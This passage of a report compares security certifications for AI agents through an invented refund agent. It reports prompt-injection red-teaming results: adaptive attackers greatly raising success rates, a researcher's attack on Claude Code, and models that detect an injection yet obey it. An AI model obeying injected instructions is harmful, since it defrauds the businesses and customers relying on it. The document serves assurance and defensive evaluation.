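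The log also needs protection. In ATI, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Nguyen and Husain altered entries in several ways, and their system detected every change. But when they deleted entries from the end, the system did not detect it, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Anyone who stole the signing key could also write a complete false history that appears valid.

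The IETF draft on removing fields also covers this problem by giving the log to a custodian that is independent of the agent's operator. The custodian can only add entries, and it issues a receipt for each one. If an entry later disappears, the receipt is evidence that it existed. An operator can still avoid a receipt by never submitting the entry. A payment company could prevent this by refusing any refund that arrives without a receipt, but refunds would then stop whenever the custodian's service was down.

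## What each certificate covers: the company, the service or the agent

Certificates identify what they cover much less precisely than a hash, which identifies one exact configuration of an agent. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can cover a whole company, a SOC 2 report covers a service as the company describes it, and an AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent. A vendor can display all three on the same web page, and buyers who assume they all cover the same thing will overestimate how much of the agent anyone has examined.

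### Six schemes compared

The table shows what an assessor examines under each scheme's rules as of late 2026.

| Scheme | Object certified | Kind of evidence | Controls specific to agents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A company's system for managing information security | An audit of routines, records and chosen safeguards | None | Whether a particular product resists a particular attack |
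| SOC 2 | The controls of a service, as management describes them | An auditor's opinion and, in a Type II report, test results | None in the standard criteria | Anything outside management's description; the model's behaviour |
| STAR for cloud | A cloud service | The provider's answers (Level 1) or an outside audit against the CCM (Level 2) | Almost none; one control mentions "malicious instructions" | Limits on an agent's tools; attacks on the agent |
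| STAR for AI Level 2 | An AI service and the management system or controls behind it | An outside audit against the AICM and a scored questionnaire | Agent boundaries, sandboxes for tools, separation of instructions from data | A set number or schedule of attacks; the customer's settings |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's system for managing AI | An audit of impact assessments, policies and records | None; its 38 controls concern AI in general | Resistance to attack; detailed technical safeguards |
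| AIUC-1 | An identified agentic system | Attacks by outside testers and an audit of controls | Limits on tools and connections, and attacks on those limits | Data centres, staff vetting, staff devices, business continuity |

What a certificate covers largely determines the evidence an auditor needs. An auditor can't test a management system by sending it a hostile email, and attacking an agent doesn't show whether the vendor vets its staff. Schellman describes ISO/IEC 42001 as covering how an organisation governs AI as a whole, and AIUC-1 as covering how it operates a specific deployment. Sensiba says an AIUC-1 auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. A company can manage AI conscientiously in general and still sell a badly built agent, and even a well-built agent can run on a poorly maintained server.

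The table lists only what each certificate typically covers. A company may limit its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to a single product, and a vendor may define an "agentic system" broadly enough to include most of its platform. A buyer has to read a certificate's scope statement to find out what it covers.

### How CSA mapped the AICM to other standards

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has compared the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) with other standards control by control, which shows much more precisely where the schemes overlap.

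The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) developed its mapping procedure for cloud services. Volunteers and outside organisations had long produced mappings for the Cloud Controls Matrix without a formal written method. Chin's *Methodology for the Mapping of the Cloud Controls Matrix* (2018) introduced a document that sets out how to match controls, identify gaps between two frameworks and organise the work. CSA's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* (2025) applied this method to the first version of the AICM. Its stated purpose was to help companies that already held AIUC-1 meet the AICM as well. The draft was open for public comment until 28 December 2025.

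An analyst checks each AICM control for an equivalent requirement in the other standard. The AICM spreadsheet then marks the control as having no gap (the other standard covers it completely), a partial gap, or a full gap (the other standard has no equivalent), as Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* explains. Where useful, CSA adds a note on what a company would still have to do.

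Some of these decisions require judgment. For example, the AICM requires a sandbox for an agent's tools, while AIUC-1 only suggests one. An analyst might record a partial gap because AIUC-1 mentions the safeguard, or a full gap because a vendor can pass without it.

Bregkou reports the results for all 247 controls in version 1.1 of the AICM.

| Compared with | CSA's rating of the match | Full gap | Partial gap | No gap |
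|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | Highest | 3 (1%) | 34 (14%) | 210 (85%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | High | 5 (2%) | 97 (39%) | 145 (59%) |
| AIUC-1, second quarter of 2026 | High | 104 (42%) | 73 (30%) | 70 (28%) |
| EU AI Act | Moderate | 85 (34%) | 112 (45%) | 50 (20%) |
| NIST's AI risk guidance | Lower | 110 (45%) | 119 (48%) | 18 (7%) |

Germany's federal cybersecurity office publishes AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services. It closely matches the AICM because both add AI controls to a cloud framework.

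The counts measure how much of the AICM each standard covers, but not how much of each standard the AICM covers. If AIUC-1 gained 50 requirements with no counterpart in the AICM, its figures would stay the same. Before STAR for AI opened, Tripwire, a security software company, reported that CSA also planned reverse mappings, which would reveal such requirements.

The mapping also compares what standards require, but not how assessors check it. A requirement that a company can meet with a written policy counts as much as one that outsiders test every three months, so the mapping doesn't show the main strength of AIUC-1, which is its regular outside testing.

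### Why AIUC-1 matches so little of the AICM

AIUC-1 fully covers 28% of the AICM's controls and has no equivalent for 42%. A company that held only AIUC-1 would still have some work to do on 177 of the 247 controls to meet the AICM.

However, 97 of the 104 full gaps are general controls that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and similar schemes, according to Bregkou. They cover areas such as physical security, staff, employees' devices, business continuity and the ability to move data between systems. If a vendor has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an auditor has already checked many of these areas, and checking them again would reveal nothing new about the agent.

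Excluding those 97 controls gives a fairer picture of how well AIUC-1 covers its intended scope. Of the remaining 150, AIUC-1 fully covers 70 (47%), partly covers 73 (49%) and misses seven (5%). It has no full gaps in the AICM's domain on threats and vulnerabilities, and Bregkou also finds strong coverage of application security, data protection, model security and identity.

The contrast with ISO/IEC 42001, which has only five full gaps, is misleading for a related reason. Cloud Security Alliance's draft *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* (2025) compared the AICM with a combination of ISO/IEC 42001 and two information security standards, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002. CSA's 2026 table names only ISO/IEC 42001, but it probably relies on the same combination, because that standard's 38 controls about managing AI could hardly match nearly everything the AICM requires for data centres and encryption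 keys. If so, CSA credited ISO/IEC 42001 with the contents of its companion standards but gave AIUC-1 no such credit.

The low match therefore mostly reflects a division of labour. But this protects a buyer only if another assessment covers the rest, and AIUC-1 does not require a vendor to hold ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. Cursor has both, along with ISO/IEC 42001. A vendor that has only AIUC-1 may never have had an outside assessor examine the subjects of those 97 controls. For a buyer, a missing ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report is a greater concern than the 28% figure.

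### The seven remaining gaps

The other seven full gaps are AI controls that, in CSA's judgment, AIUC-1 lacks. Bregkou names five of them.

| AICM control | Subject |
|---|---|
| AIS-15 | Separating instructions from data, to resist prompt injection |
| MDS-13 | Saving models securely as files |
| DSP-24 | The relevance and differentiation of training data |
| SEF-04 | Testing the response to AI incidents |
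| STA-09 | A bill of materials listing what a service is made of |

AIUC-1 has a gap for AIS-15 because it doesn't require the application to be built so that the model can distinguish instructions from data. The gap is less serious for a buyer than it looks, since no current model can make this distinction reliably and AIUC-1 does address prompt injection through monitoring, filters and quarterly test attacks.

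MDS-13 addresses the risk that a model file contains hidden code that runs when someone loads it. AIUC-1's July 2026 release lists scanning model files for malicious content as an optional safeguard, so the gap is arguably partial. MDS-13 and DSP-24 matter mainly to companies that train or host models, and few sellers of support agents do either.

The gaps for SEF-04 and STA-09 matter more for an ordinary agent. AIUC-1 requires plans for security breaches, harmful output and invented answers, but its published controls do not require anyone to rehearse them. Without a rehearsal, the vendor of a refund agent might discover during a real fraud that the person who can freeze payments is on holiday. A bill of materials would let the vendor check immediately whether its agent uses a common software component in which someone has found a flaw.

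### CSA as judge of its own matrix

CSA wrote the AICM, chose the mapping method and decided what counted as a gap. It has an interest in finding gaps because each one is a reason to adopt the AICM, and Bregkou presents the seven gaps as protections that the AICM adds. CSA also has reasons to be generous to AIUC-1, since it contributed to the standard and announced the AIUC-1 trustmark for its registry two weeks before publishing the figures.

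The ratings are harder to defend than the counts. AIUC-1 has a larger share of full gaps than the EU AI Act, yet CSA rates its match "High" and the Act's only "Moderate". CSA explains that AIUC-1 omits general controls on purpose. But Bregkou gives much the same explanation for NIST's guidance, which leaves infrastructure security to a companion document, and CSA rates that match "Lower". Readers can ignore the ratings and use the counts, which they can check because CSA publishes the mappings with the matrix.

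### Three failures of a refund agent

In an invented example, a shop uses a support agent that answers customers by chat and email and can issue refunds of up to $100. A software vendor sells the agent and runs it on servers rented from a hosting company. The hosting company has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report and a Level 2 entry in STAR for cloud. The vendor has certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, and Level 2 of STAR for AI under the March 2026 rules. The shop has no certificates.

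Three things go wrong. The host leaves a server unpatched, and an intruder gets in through a known flaw. A fraudster hides instructions in an email, and the agent follows them and pays out $90. A shop employee connects the agent to the payment system through an administrator's account and removes the refund limit, and the agent refunds a $4,000 order by mistake. The table shows which assessments would have examined each weakness.

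| Assessment and holder | Unpatched server | Malicious email | Too much access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 (host) | Yes | No | No |
| SOC 2 Type II (host) | Yes | No | No |
| STAR for cloud, Level 2 (host) | Yes | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (vendor) | No | Only as a risk to consider | No |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 (vendor) | Only through checks on suppliers | Yes, with tests at the auditor's discretion | No |
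| AIUC-1 (vendor) | Only through an optional safeguard | Yes, with attacks every quarter | No |

All three of the host's assessments deal with patching. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would ask how the host finds and repairs known flaws. A SOC 2 auditor would probably check when the host patched a sample of servers, and the CCM has a domain on threats and vulnerabilities. An auditor who works from a sample could still miss a single unpatched server.

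The vendor's assessors are less likely to find the server's flaw. For STAR for AI, the auditor would ask how the vendor checks its suppliers, and might accept the host's certificate as the answer. AIUC-1 lists scanning the hosting environment for known flaws under B008, but AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the July 2026 submission that reproduces the standard, marks this as something vendors "may" do. Another requirement, B004, has vendors simulate attacks on the agent's public interface. Because B004 is meant to stop outsiders from copying the model through repeated queries, these simulated attacks would expose the server's flaw only by chance.

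This failure also shows that a match between two standards doesn't guarantee that they require the same checks. CSA found no full gap between AIUC-1 and the AICM on threats and vulnerabilities, yet a vendor could pass AIUC-1 without anyone checking whether its host patches the servers.

The host's certificates are irrelevant to the malicious email, because its servers worked as they should. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might ask whether the vendor had considered fraud, but would not send the agent a fraudulent message. A STAR for AI auditor would check the $100 limit, which also worked, and how the application separates instructions from data. That auditor might also try a prompt injection, though CSA's guidelines focus on text that users type.

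AIUC-1 addresses this weakness most directly, because it requires outsiders to test for both prompt injection and unauthorised tool calls. But if the vendor had submitted only the agent's chat version for certification, those tests would not have covered email, which the fraudster used.

None of the six assessments would have examined the excessive access, because the shop created it and no assessor looked at the shop. AIUC-1 requires transaction caps, and an auditor could have confirmed that the vendor's product had one, but could not have known that a customer would later remove it. The shop might have learned of the risk from a document that divides security duties between the vendor and its customers, but AIUC-1 makes that document optional too.

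AIUC acknowledges this limit. It advised the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a customer has properly configured and controlled a particular use of AI. AIUC also distinguishes certification, which shows that something meets stated criteria, from assurance about a specific deployment.

The AICM makes the AI customer responsible for controls within its own organisation, but this has an effect only if somebody assesses the shop. The shop could seek its own ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and an auditor would then look at how it grants access. It could also have its deployment assessed against AIUC-1, but a small shop is unlikely to pay for either.

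The vendor could solve this more cheaply by building in a refund limit that customers cannot remove. The limit would then be part of the certified product, and AIUC's testers could attack it.

### Who chooses the scope

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides, before testing begins, what counts as an agent, which one to certify, and which tools, data flows and deployment context the audit covers. A vendor that sells both a chatbot that explains the returns policy and an agent that pays refunds could certify only the chatbot and call itself AIUC-1 certified.

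AIUC partly answered the point about definitions in July 2026, when it proposed two definitions for the Financial Stability Board's glossary. The first defines an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can, with some autonomy, choose, order and carry out actions. The second defines an agentic system, which also includes everything around the agent, from its instructions and permissions to the people who oversee it. But the requirements and controls that AIUC attached to the same submission still do not define "AI agent".

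Defining "agent" would solve only the smaller part of the problem. The definition would probably exclude the returns chatbot, which takes no actions beyond answering, but a vendor with two products that met it could still certify only the safer one.

AIUC's scoping rules make it harder for the vendor to leave out awkward requirements, because they match the requirements to the agent's capabilities, architecture and context. The process has included a scoping questionnaire about capabilities since early 2026, according to *AIUC-1*. A vendor that submits the refund agent should find it difficult to avoid the tests of tool calls, because the agent calls a payment tool. However, the vendor can still choose not to submit an awkward agent.

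Schellman says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the most serious consequences if they fail. This makes sense for finding weaknesses, but a company that mainly wants a certification logo for its website has a reason to start with its least risky agents.

The strongest reply to Zeltser is that older schemes allow the same freedom, as he notes of SOC 2. Management writes the description that a SOC 2 auditor examines, and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may cover only some of a provider's products. According to Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, the organisation also defines its own AI management system and the roles within it for ISO/IEC 42001. Somebody has to set the scope, and the vendor knows the product best. Requiring vendors to certify every agent at once would also make certification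 too expensive for many small companies.

This freedom is riskier with agents, though. A buyer can form a rough idea of what "the accounting service" includes, but cannot see which instructions, tools and memory the agent had when testers attacked it. Connecting one payment tool can turn a harmless assistant into an agent that moves money, and its name may stay the same.

A SOC 2 report also gives readers some protection that a certificate doesn't, because it includes management's description of the system and the auditor's opinion on whether that description is fair. A buyer who sees only the AIUC-1 trustmark gets neither. The combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance announced in October 2026 could improve on this if its reports describe the agent in similar detail.

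AIUC has already written a good template for such a description. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that the boundary of an assessment may include the following:

- the model and its version, the instructions and the guardrails
- sources of information, memory and stored state
- tools, connected systems and other agents
- accounts, permissions and limits on money, time and volume
- points where a person must approve an action
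- monitoring, recovery, the production environment and outside suppliers

Publishing a list of this kind for every certified agent would largely answer Zeltser's objection. AIUC recommends such a list for assessments by financial institutions, but the published requirements of its own standard do not require vendors to give buyers one.

### What to read in a scope statement

Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered. He warns that if the scope mentions only "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses. *What Is the AIUC-1 Standard?*, from Fini, which sells support agents, adds to this list the channels customers use to reach the agent and the actions it may take.

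The shop can learn a lot from even a short statement by the vendor, such as this invented one: "Refund Assistant 3.2, web chat, standard configuration. Tools: order lookup, outgoing email, refunds up to $100. Excludes hosting and customer-built tools."

| Wording | What the shop should conclude or ask |
|---|---|
| "Refund Assistant 3.2" | Is this the version the shop runs, and which model does it use? |
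| "web chat" | Nobody tested how the agent handles incoming email |
| "standard configuration" | The shop's own refund policy and permissions were not part of the assessment |
| "refunds up to $100" | The results may not apply if the shop raises the limit |
| "Excludes hosting" | The shop needs the host's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report |
| "Excludes customer-built tools" | The shop must test any tool that it connects itself |

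The statement also does not mention memory, so the shop should ask whether the testers tried to plant false information that the agent would use later. It does not mention other agents either. If a courier's agent can message the refund agent, the shop has a further risk to consider. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents in ways that no single organisation's controls can reach. For AIUC-1, the shop should also ask which optional safeguards the auditor examined.

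ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover management systems. An ISO/IEC 27001 scope may list offices and departments, so the shop should check that it includes the team that builds and runs the agent. For ISO/IEC 42001, the shop should also check which role the certificate covers. If it covers only a vendor's use of AI in its own offices, the shop would learn almost nothing from it about the agents that the vendor sells.

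The comparison is easier if the shop first writes down how it intends to use the agent. AIUC calls this the operating envelope, which covers the tasks, users, data, tools, limits and approval rules under which an organisation allows the system to work. The shop can then compare its list with the vendor's scope statement and decide how to handle each difference. In the example, it could keep the $100 limit, give the agent a restricted payment account, and turn off the email channel until the vendor's testers have attacked it.

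## What a passed test shows, and for how long

Suppose the shop learns that testers attacked the exact version of the refund agent it uses, by email as well as chat, and that every attack failed. How much protection it should expect still depends on how many attacks the testers tried, how they chose them, and what has changed since.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

If an agent has the same chance, p, of failing each test, and no test affects another, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails one test in 100 would pass 50 in a row about 61% of the time, so 50 straight passes are weak evidence that an agent fails less often than that.

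Statisticians usually express this as an upper bound. They look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher failure rate would make the clean run even less likely, so statisticians treat this value as the highest plausible rate and call it the 95% upper bound. When the number of tests, n, is more than a few dozen, the bound is close to 3/n.

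| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million similar attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Up to about 58,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | Up to about 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | Up to about 600 |

CSA's draft scheme for agents sets a minimum of 50 tests, and the larger of the two figures quoted for AIUC-1 is 5,000. The true failure rate could be far below the upper bound that either number of tests gives.

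Even a very low attack success rate can be too high if attempts cost nothing. If attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time, a fraudster who sent 1,000 messages would have about a 45% chance of at least one success.

The number of tests can also exaggerate how much the testers learned. Anthropic hired an outside firm to attack Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, in auto mode, where an automatic check replaces requests for the user's approval. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and that no attack succeeded. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.4%. But if the agent nearly always responds the same way to a given scenario, repeating it adds little information, and the bound is closer to the 4.1% that 72 tests would give.

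If testers find three failures in 5,000 attempts and the vendor fixes them, the other 4,997 results describe the version before the fix. Testers may repeat only the three attacks that worked, but if an attack fails once, that is poor evidence that the fix worked. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks on the same models and found that many did not work every time, although attacks on the more resistant models still succeeded in at least half of the reruns. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing on one repeat even if nothing was fixed, and about a 3% chance of failing on five in a row.

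### Why the bound fails against a determined attacker

The upper bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Real attackers look for something the testers missed, and once they find it they can use it repeatedly.

This happened with Claude Code. After the outside firm reported a success rate of zero, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. That is far above both 0.4% and 4.1%. The arithmetic behind those two figures was correct, but Rehberger's attack was unlike the ones the firm had tried.

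Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on a larger scale in *BrowseSafe++*. They collected prompt injections, most of them from real websites, and tried them on seven agents in 1,024 tasks. An automated attacker then revised each failed injection in response to what the agent did, for up to 64 attempts per task.

| Model behind the agent | Original injection succeeded | Revised injection succeeded | Revised, when the goal was to change something |
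|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

Only five of the 1,024 original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5. A tester who stopped there would have calculated an upper bound of about 1% on the attack success rate, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 65% of the tasks. The original injections were also a poor basis for ranking the models, because Kimi K2 looked about as safe as GPT-5.5 until the attacker began to adapt.

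The last column matters most for a refund agent because it covers attacks meant to make the agent change something, such as a file or a message, rather than give a false answer. Every model resisted these attacks better, and Sonnet 5 resisted them much better.

A fraudster would usually have less information than this automated attacker, which had access to the agent's response to each attempt. But if anyone can buy the refund agent, a fraudster could open an account with the vendor and practise on a private copy.

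An attack's success depends on the attacker's goal as well as the wording. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares a standard set of goals with goals close to the agent's proper task. For the refund agent, a closer goal might be to pay the right customer the wrong amount. Across seven recent models, the success rate on the first attempt was 0 to 2.2% for the standard goals and 3.4 to 16.4% for the closer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had almost equal rates on the standard goals, at 0.8% and 0.7%, but attacks with the closer goals succeeded four times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. When the goal was also harmful, the rates were lower, at 1.4 to 5.7%. A test that covers only actions plainly outside the agent's task will therefore miss less obvious errors.

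An attack can also fail because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist prompt injection, reports that an adaptive attack tool made no progress against this defence in most configurations. The paper does not treat this result as support for the defence, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". An assessor who reports that an automated attacker found nothing should be able to show that the same attacker succeeds against another agent of similar strength.

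Fixed tests become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too well for the tests to reveal much. OpenAI responded by training a model to invent new attacks. An agent built on a recent model may easily pass an old set of attacks even if its vendor has done little to protect it.

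### Results that do not carry over to other conditions

A test can also mislead when nobody adapts, if the agent works in different conditions from those of the test, such as a different interface. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

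A test result also depends on how the attack reaches the agent. An attacker can type instructions to the agent directly or hide them in material the agent reads, such as an email. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means it failed well over 100 times as often on indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. A vendor's score for direct attacks alone is therefore little evidence of how secure an agent is if it reads email.

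A model can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Chen and colleagues asked each model whether a web page contained a prompt injection, then separately gave it a task on the same page. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed the injection, it had correctly flagged the page when asked. A vendor might therefore show an assessor that its model detects injections and still sell an agent that obeys them.

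It may not even be clear which model the testers attacked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that a filter sends requests that seem to involve sensitive subjects, such as cybersecurity, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one set of coding tests, attackers succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so a certificate that named only Fable 5.1 would omit the model responsible for every failure.

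The same document corrects an error in earlier results. Gray Swan, the specialist company that ran the tests, had reported some results as coming from the model with extended reasoning switched off, but a change in a default setting had left it on.

OpenAI has made a similar point about its own tests of whether a model behaves as intended. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

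### How often current agents fall to prompt injection

Public competitions provide some of the largest samples of attacks, because they reward hundreds of people for trying different ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one where almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. When the organisers replayed a selection of the attacks, most models failed almost every type of task within ten attempts.

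Gray Swan held a later competition with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the total. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, also keep the agent's reply from revealing it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop from 27.1% does not measure progress, because the tasks and the definition of success were different.

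In this competition, Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. A vendor could truthfully report either a 0.5% failure rate per attempt or failures in 35% of scenarios, so a buyer judging a certificate needs both figures. The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so a longer competition would probably have found more.

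The rates probably overstate the risk from a single attempt in ordinary use, because participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a fraudster would have to guess. The models were also about a year old by late 2026.

Newer models do better on attacks selected from these competitions. Gray Swan ran 1,804 of these attacks against recent models for Anthropic's system card. The chance that at least one attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. For Claude Opus 5, it was 0.4% and 4.8%. The best model from another company reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published the comparison, and its own models did very well in it, but differences this large suggest that a vendor's choice of model considerably affects security.

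The same system card shows how quickly such figures can change when the attacker improves. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It then trained a stronger version, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
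| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The extra safeguards are programs that inspect what an agent's tools return and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. They helped greatly, but the stronger attacker still got past them in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios for each model. Anthropic considers the test deliberately permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it later attacked. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

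Across these results, the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 5 ranges from 0.4% to 91%, depending on who attacks it, how often and where. Saying that an agent "passed" therefore means little without a description of the attacker. Anyone relying on a certificate needs to know how many attempts the testers made at each scenario, whether they could adapt their attacks, and whether the agent had its usual safeguards.

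A company certified under AIUC-1 receives an audit report with the test results as well as a certificate and a badge, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from another seller of support agents. The shop can ask the vendor for that report. Certification schemes could also publish agents' test results while keeping the attacks secret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes failure rates for 78 model releases on tests of dangerous behaviour but keeps the test questions private.

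### How long each kind of evidence stands

Test results also age, and the certificates based on them remain valid for very different lengths of time.

| Evidence | How long it stands | Longest planned gap between outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Three years | About a year |
| SOC 2 Type II report | No expiry date; covers a past period, typically 6 to 12 months | About a year, if the company renews it annually |
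| AIUC-1 certificate | 12 months | Three months for attacks, a year for the audit of controls |
| Runtime attestation | Until the next measurement | Seconds or minutes, depending on the system |

A SOC 2 report read in December may cover a period that ended in June. Companies often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed. The auditor does not vouch for that letter, so the buyer has only the company's word for those months.

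Model developers release new models on a much shorter cycle than most of these schedules. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released the model's successor ten weeks later, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At that pace, a three-year ISO certificate would span about 16 models and a one-year AIUC-1 certificate about five. AIUC-1 certification takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks, according to Fin, so a vendor that always adopts the newest model could be due for an upgrade soon after its certificate arrives.

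The vendor can keep the older model for a while, and this is often sensible. But developers eventually withdraw old models, and a new one may resist attacks that the old one does not.

If a vendor switches models at a random point between quarterly tests, outside testers will attack the new version about six weeks later on average. With annual audits, the average wait is six months, and the auditor may never attack the agent.

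### Which changes lead to a new assessment

A scheme can shorten this wait by requiring a new assessment whenever the agent changes. The ISO standards, SOC 2 and STAR for AI treat changes to an agent's model, instructions, tools and permissions in much the same way.

Under ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, a company has to reassess its risks when it plans a significant change. Its own staff do this, and an outside auditor may review their work at the next yearly visit. Under SOC 2, a change to the agent triggers nothing until the next audit, when the auditor may or may not include it in a sample. The AI Controls Matrix behind STAR for AI has a stricter written requirement, an independent assessment for any significant change, but the company decides which changes are significant and has to pay for each assessment.

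AIUC-1 and runtime attestation distinguish more finely between kinds of change.

| Change to the refund agent | AIUC-1 | Runtime attestation |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Approval and internal tests | A mismatch, if the model's developer reports the change |
| Rewritten instructions | Approval and internal tests, if the instructions are materially different | A mismatch after any edit |
| New tool | Approval and internal tests, if the vendor considers the change important | A mismatch, if the measurement includes the list of tools |
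| Wider permissions | The same as for a new tool | Often no mismatch, because another system may store the permissions |

Wider permissions are the weakest point in both columns. If the shop raises the refund limit in its payment system from $100 to $5,000, the agent's software doesn't change, so attestation will still confirm that the approved version is running. The vendor may not know about the new limit either. Yet a successful prompt injection could now cost 50 times as much. The shop needs its own rule for these changes, such as requiring a second employee to approve any increase in the agent's authority.

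It would also help if schemes based their response to a change in an agent on the damage the change could cause. A new payment tool justifies another round of test attacks even if the vendor connects it the day after the agent passes a test.

Triggers based on changes to the agent cannot detect improvements in attacks. In Anthropic's system card, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% between two sets of coding tests because Gray Swan had trained a better attacker. The model had not changed, so runtime attestation would have shown a perfect match throughout. Only new tests can reveal this kind of decline in security, so quarterly attack tests are worthwhile even for an agent that never changes, as long as the testers update their methods.

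### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

All of this evidence concerns tests. A buyer would most like to know whether certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones, but there appear to be no public data on this for AIUC-1 or STAR for AI because both are too new.

Older certificates offer some guidance. Cyber Essentials covers basic safeguards such as prompt software updates, and the British government reports that organisations with the controls it requires make 92% fewer insurance claims. There seems to be no comparable public figure for ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, although companies have used both for many years.

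A difference in claims may have causes other than certification. Companies that seek a certificate may already have been more careful, and might have had few breaches without one. Bias can also make certification look less effective than it is. Large companies with valuable data are more likely to need a certificate and to attract skilled attackers, and some companies seek certification because they have just had a breach. Certified companies may also keep better logs, and so discover and report breaches that others would miss.

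Unlike the schemes for agents, Cyber Essentials requires a short list of specific technical safeguards against common attacks. ISO/IEC 27001 lets each company choose its safeguards, and prompt injection has no remedy as dependable as a software update. A large benefit from Cyber Essentials is therefore weak evidence that other certificates bring a similar benefit.

A good study of whether certification reduces breaches would need many companies. Suppose 5% of uncertified vendors had a serious agent breach each year and certification halved that rate. Researchers would need about 900 certified and 900 uncertified vendors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. If certification reduced the rate only to 4%, they would need about 6,700 in each group. AIUC-1 probably has far too few holders for such a study.

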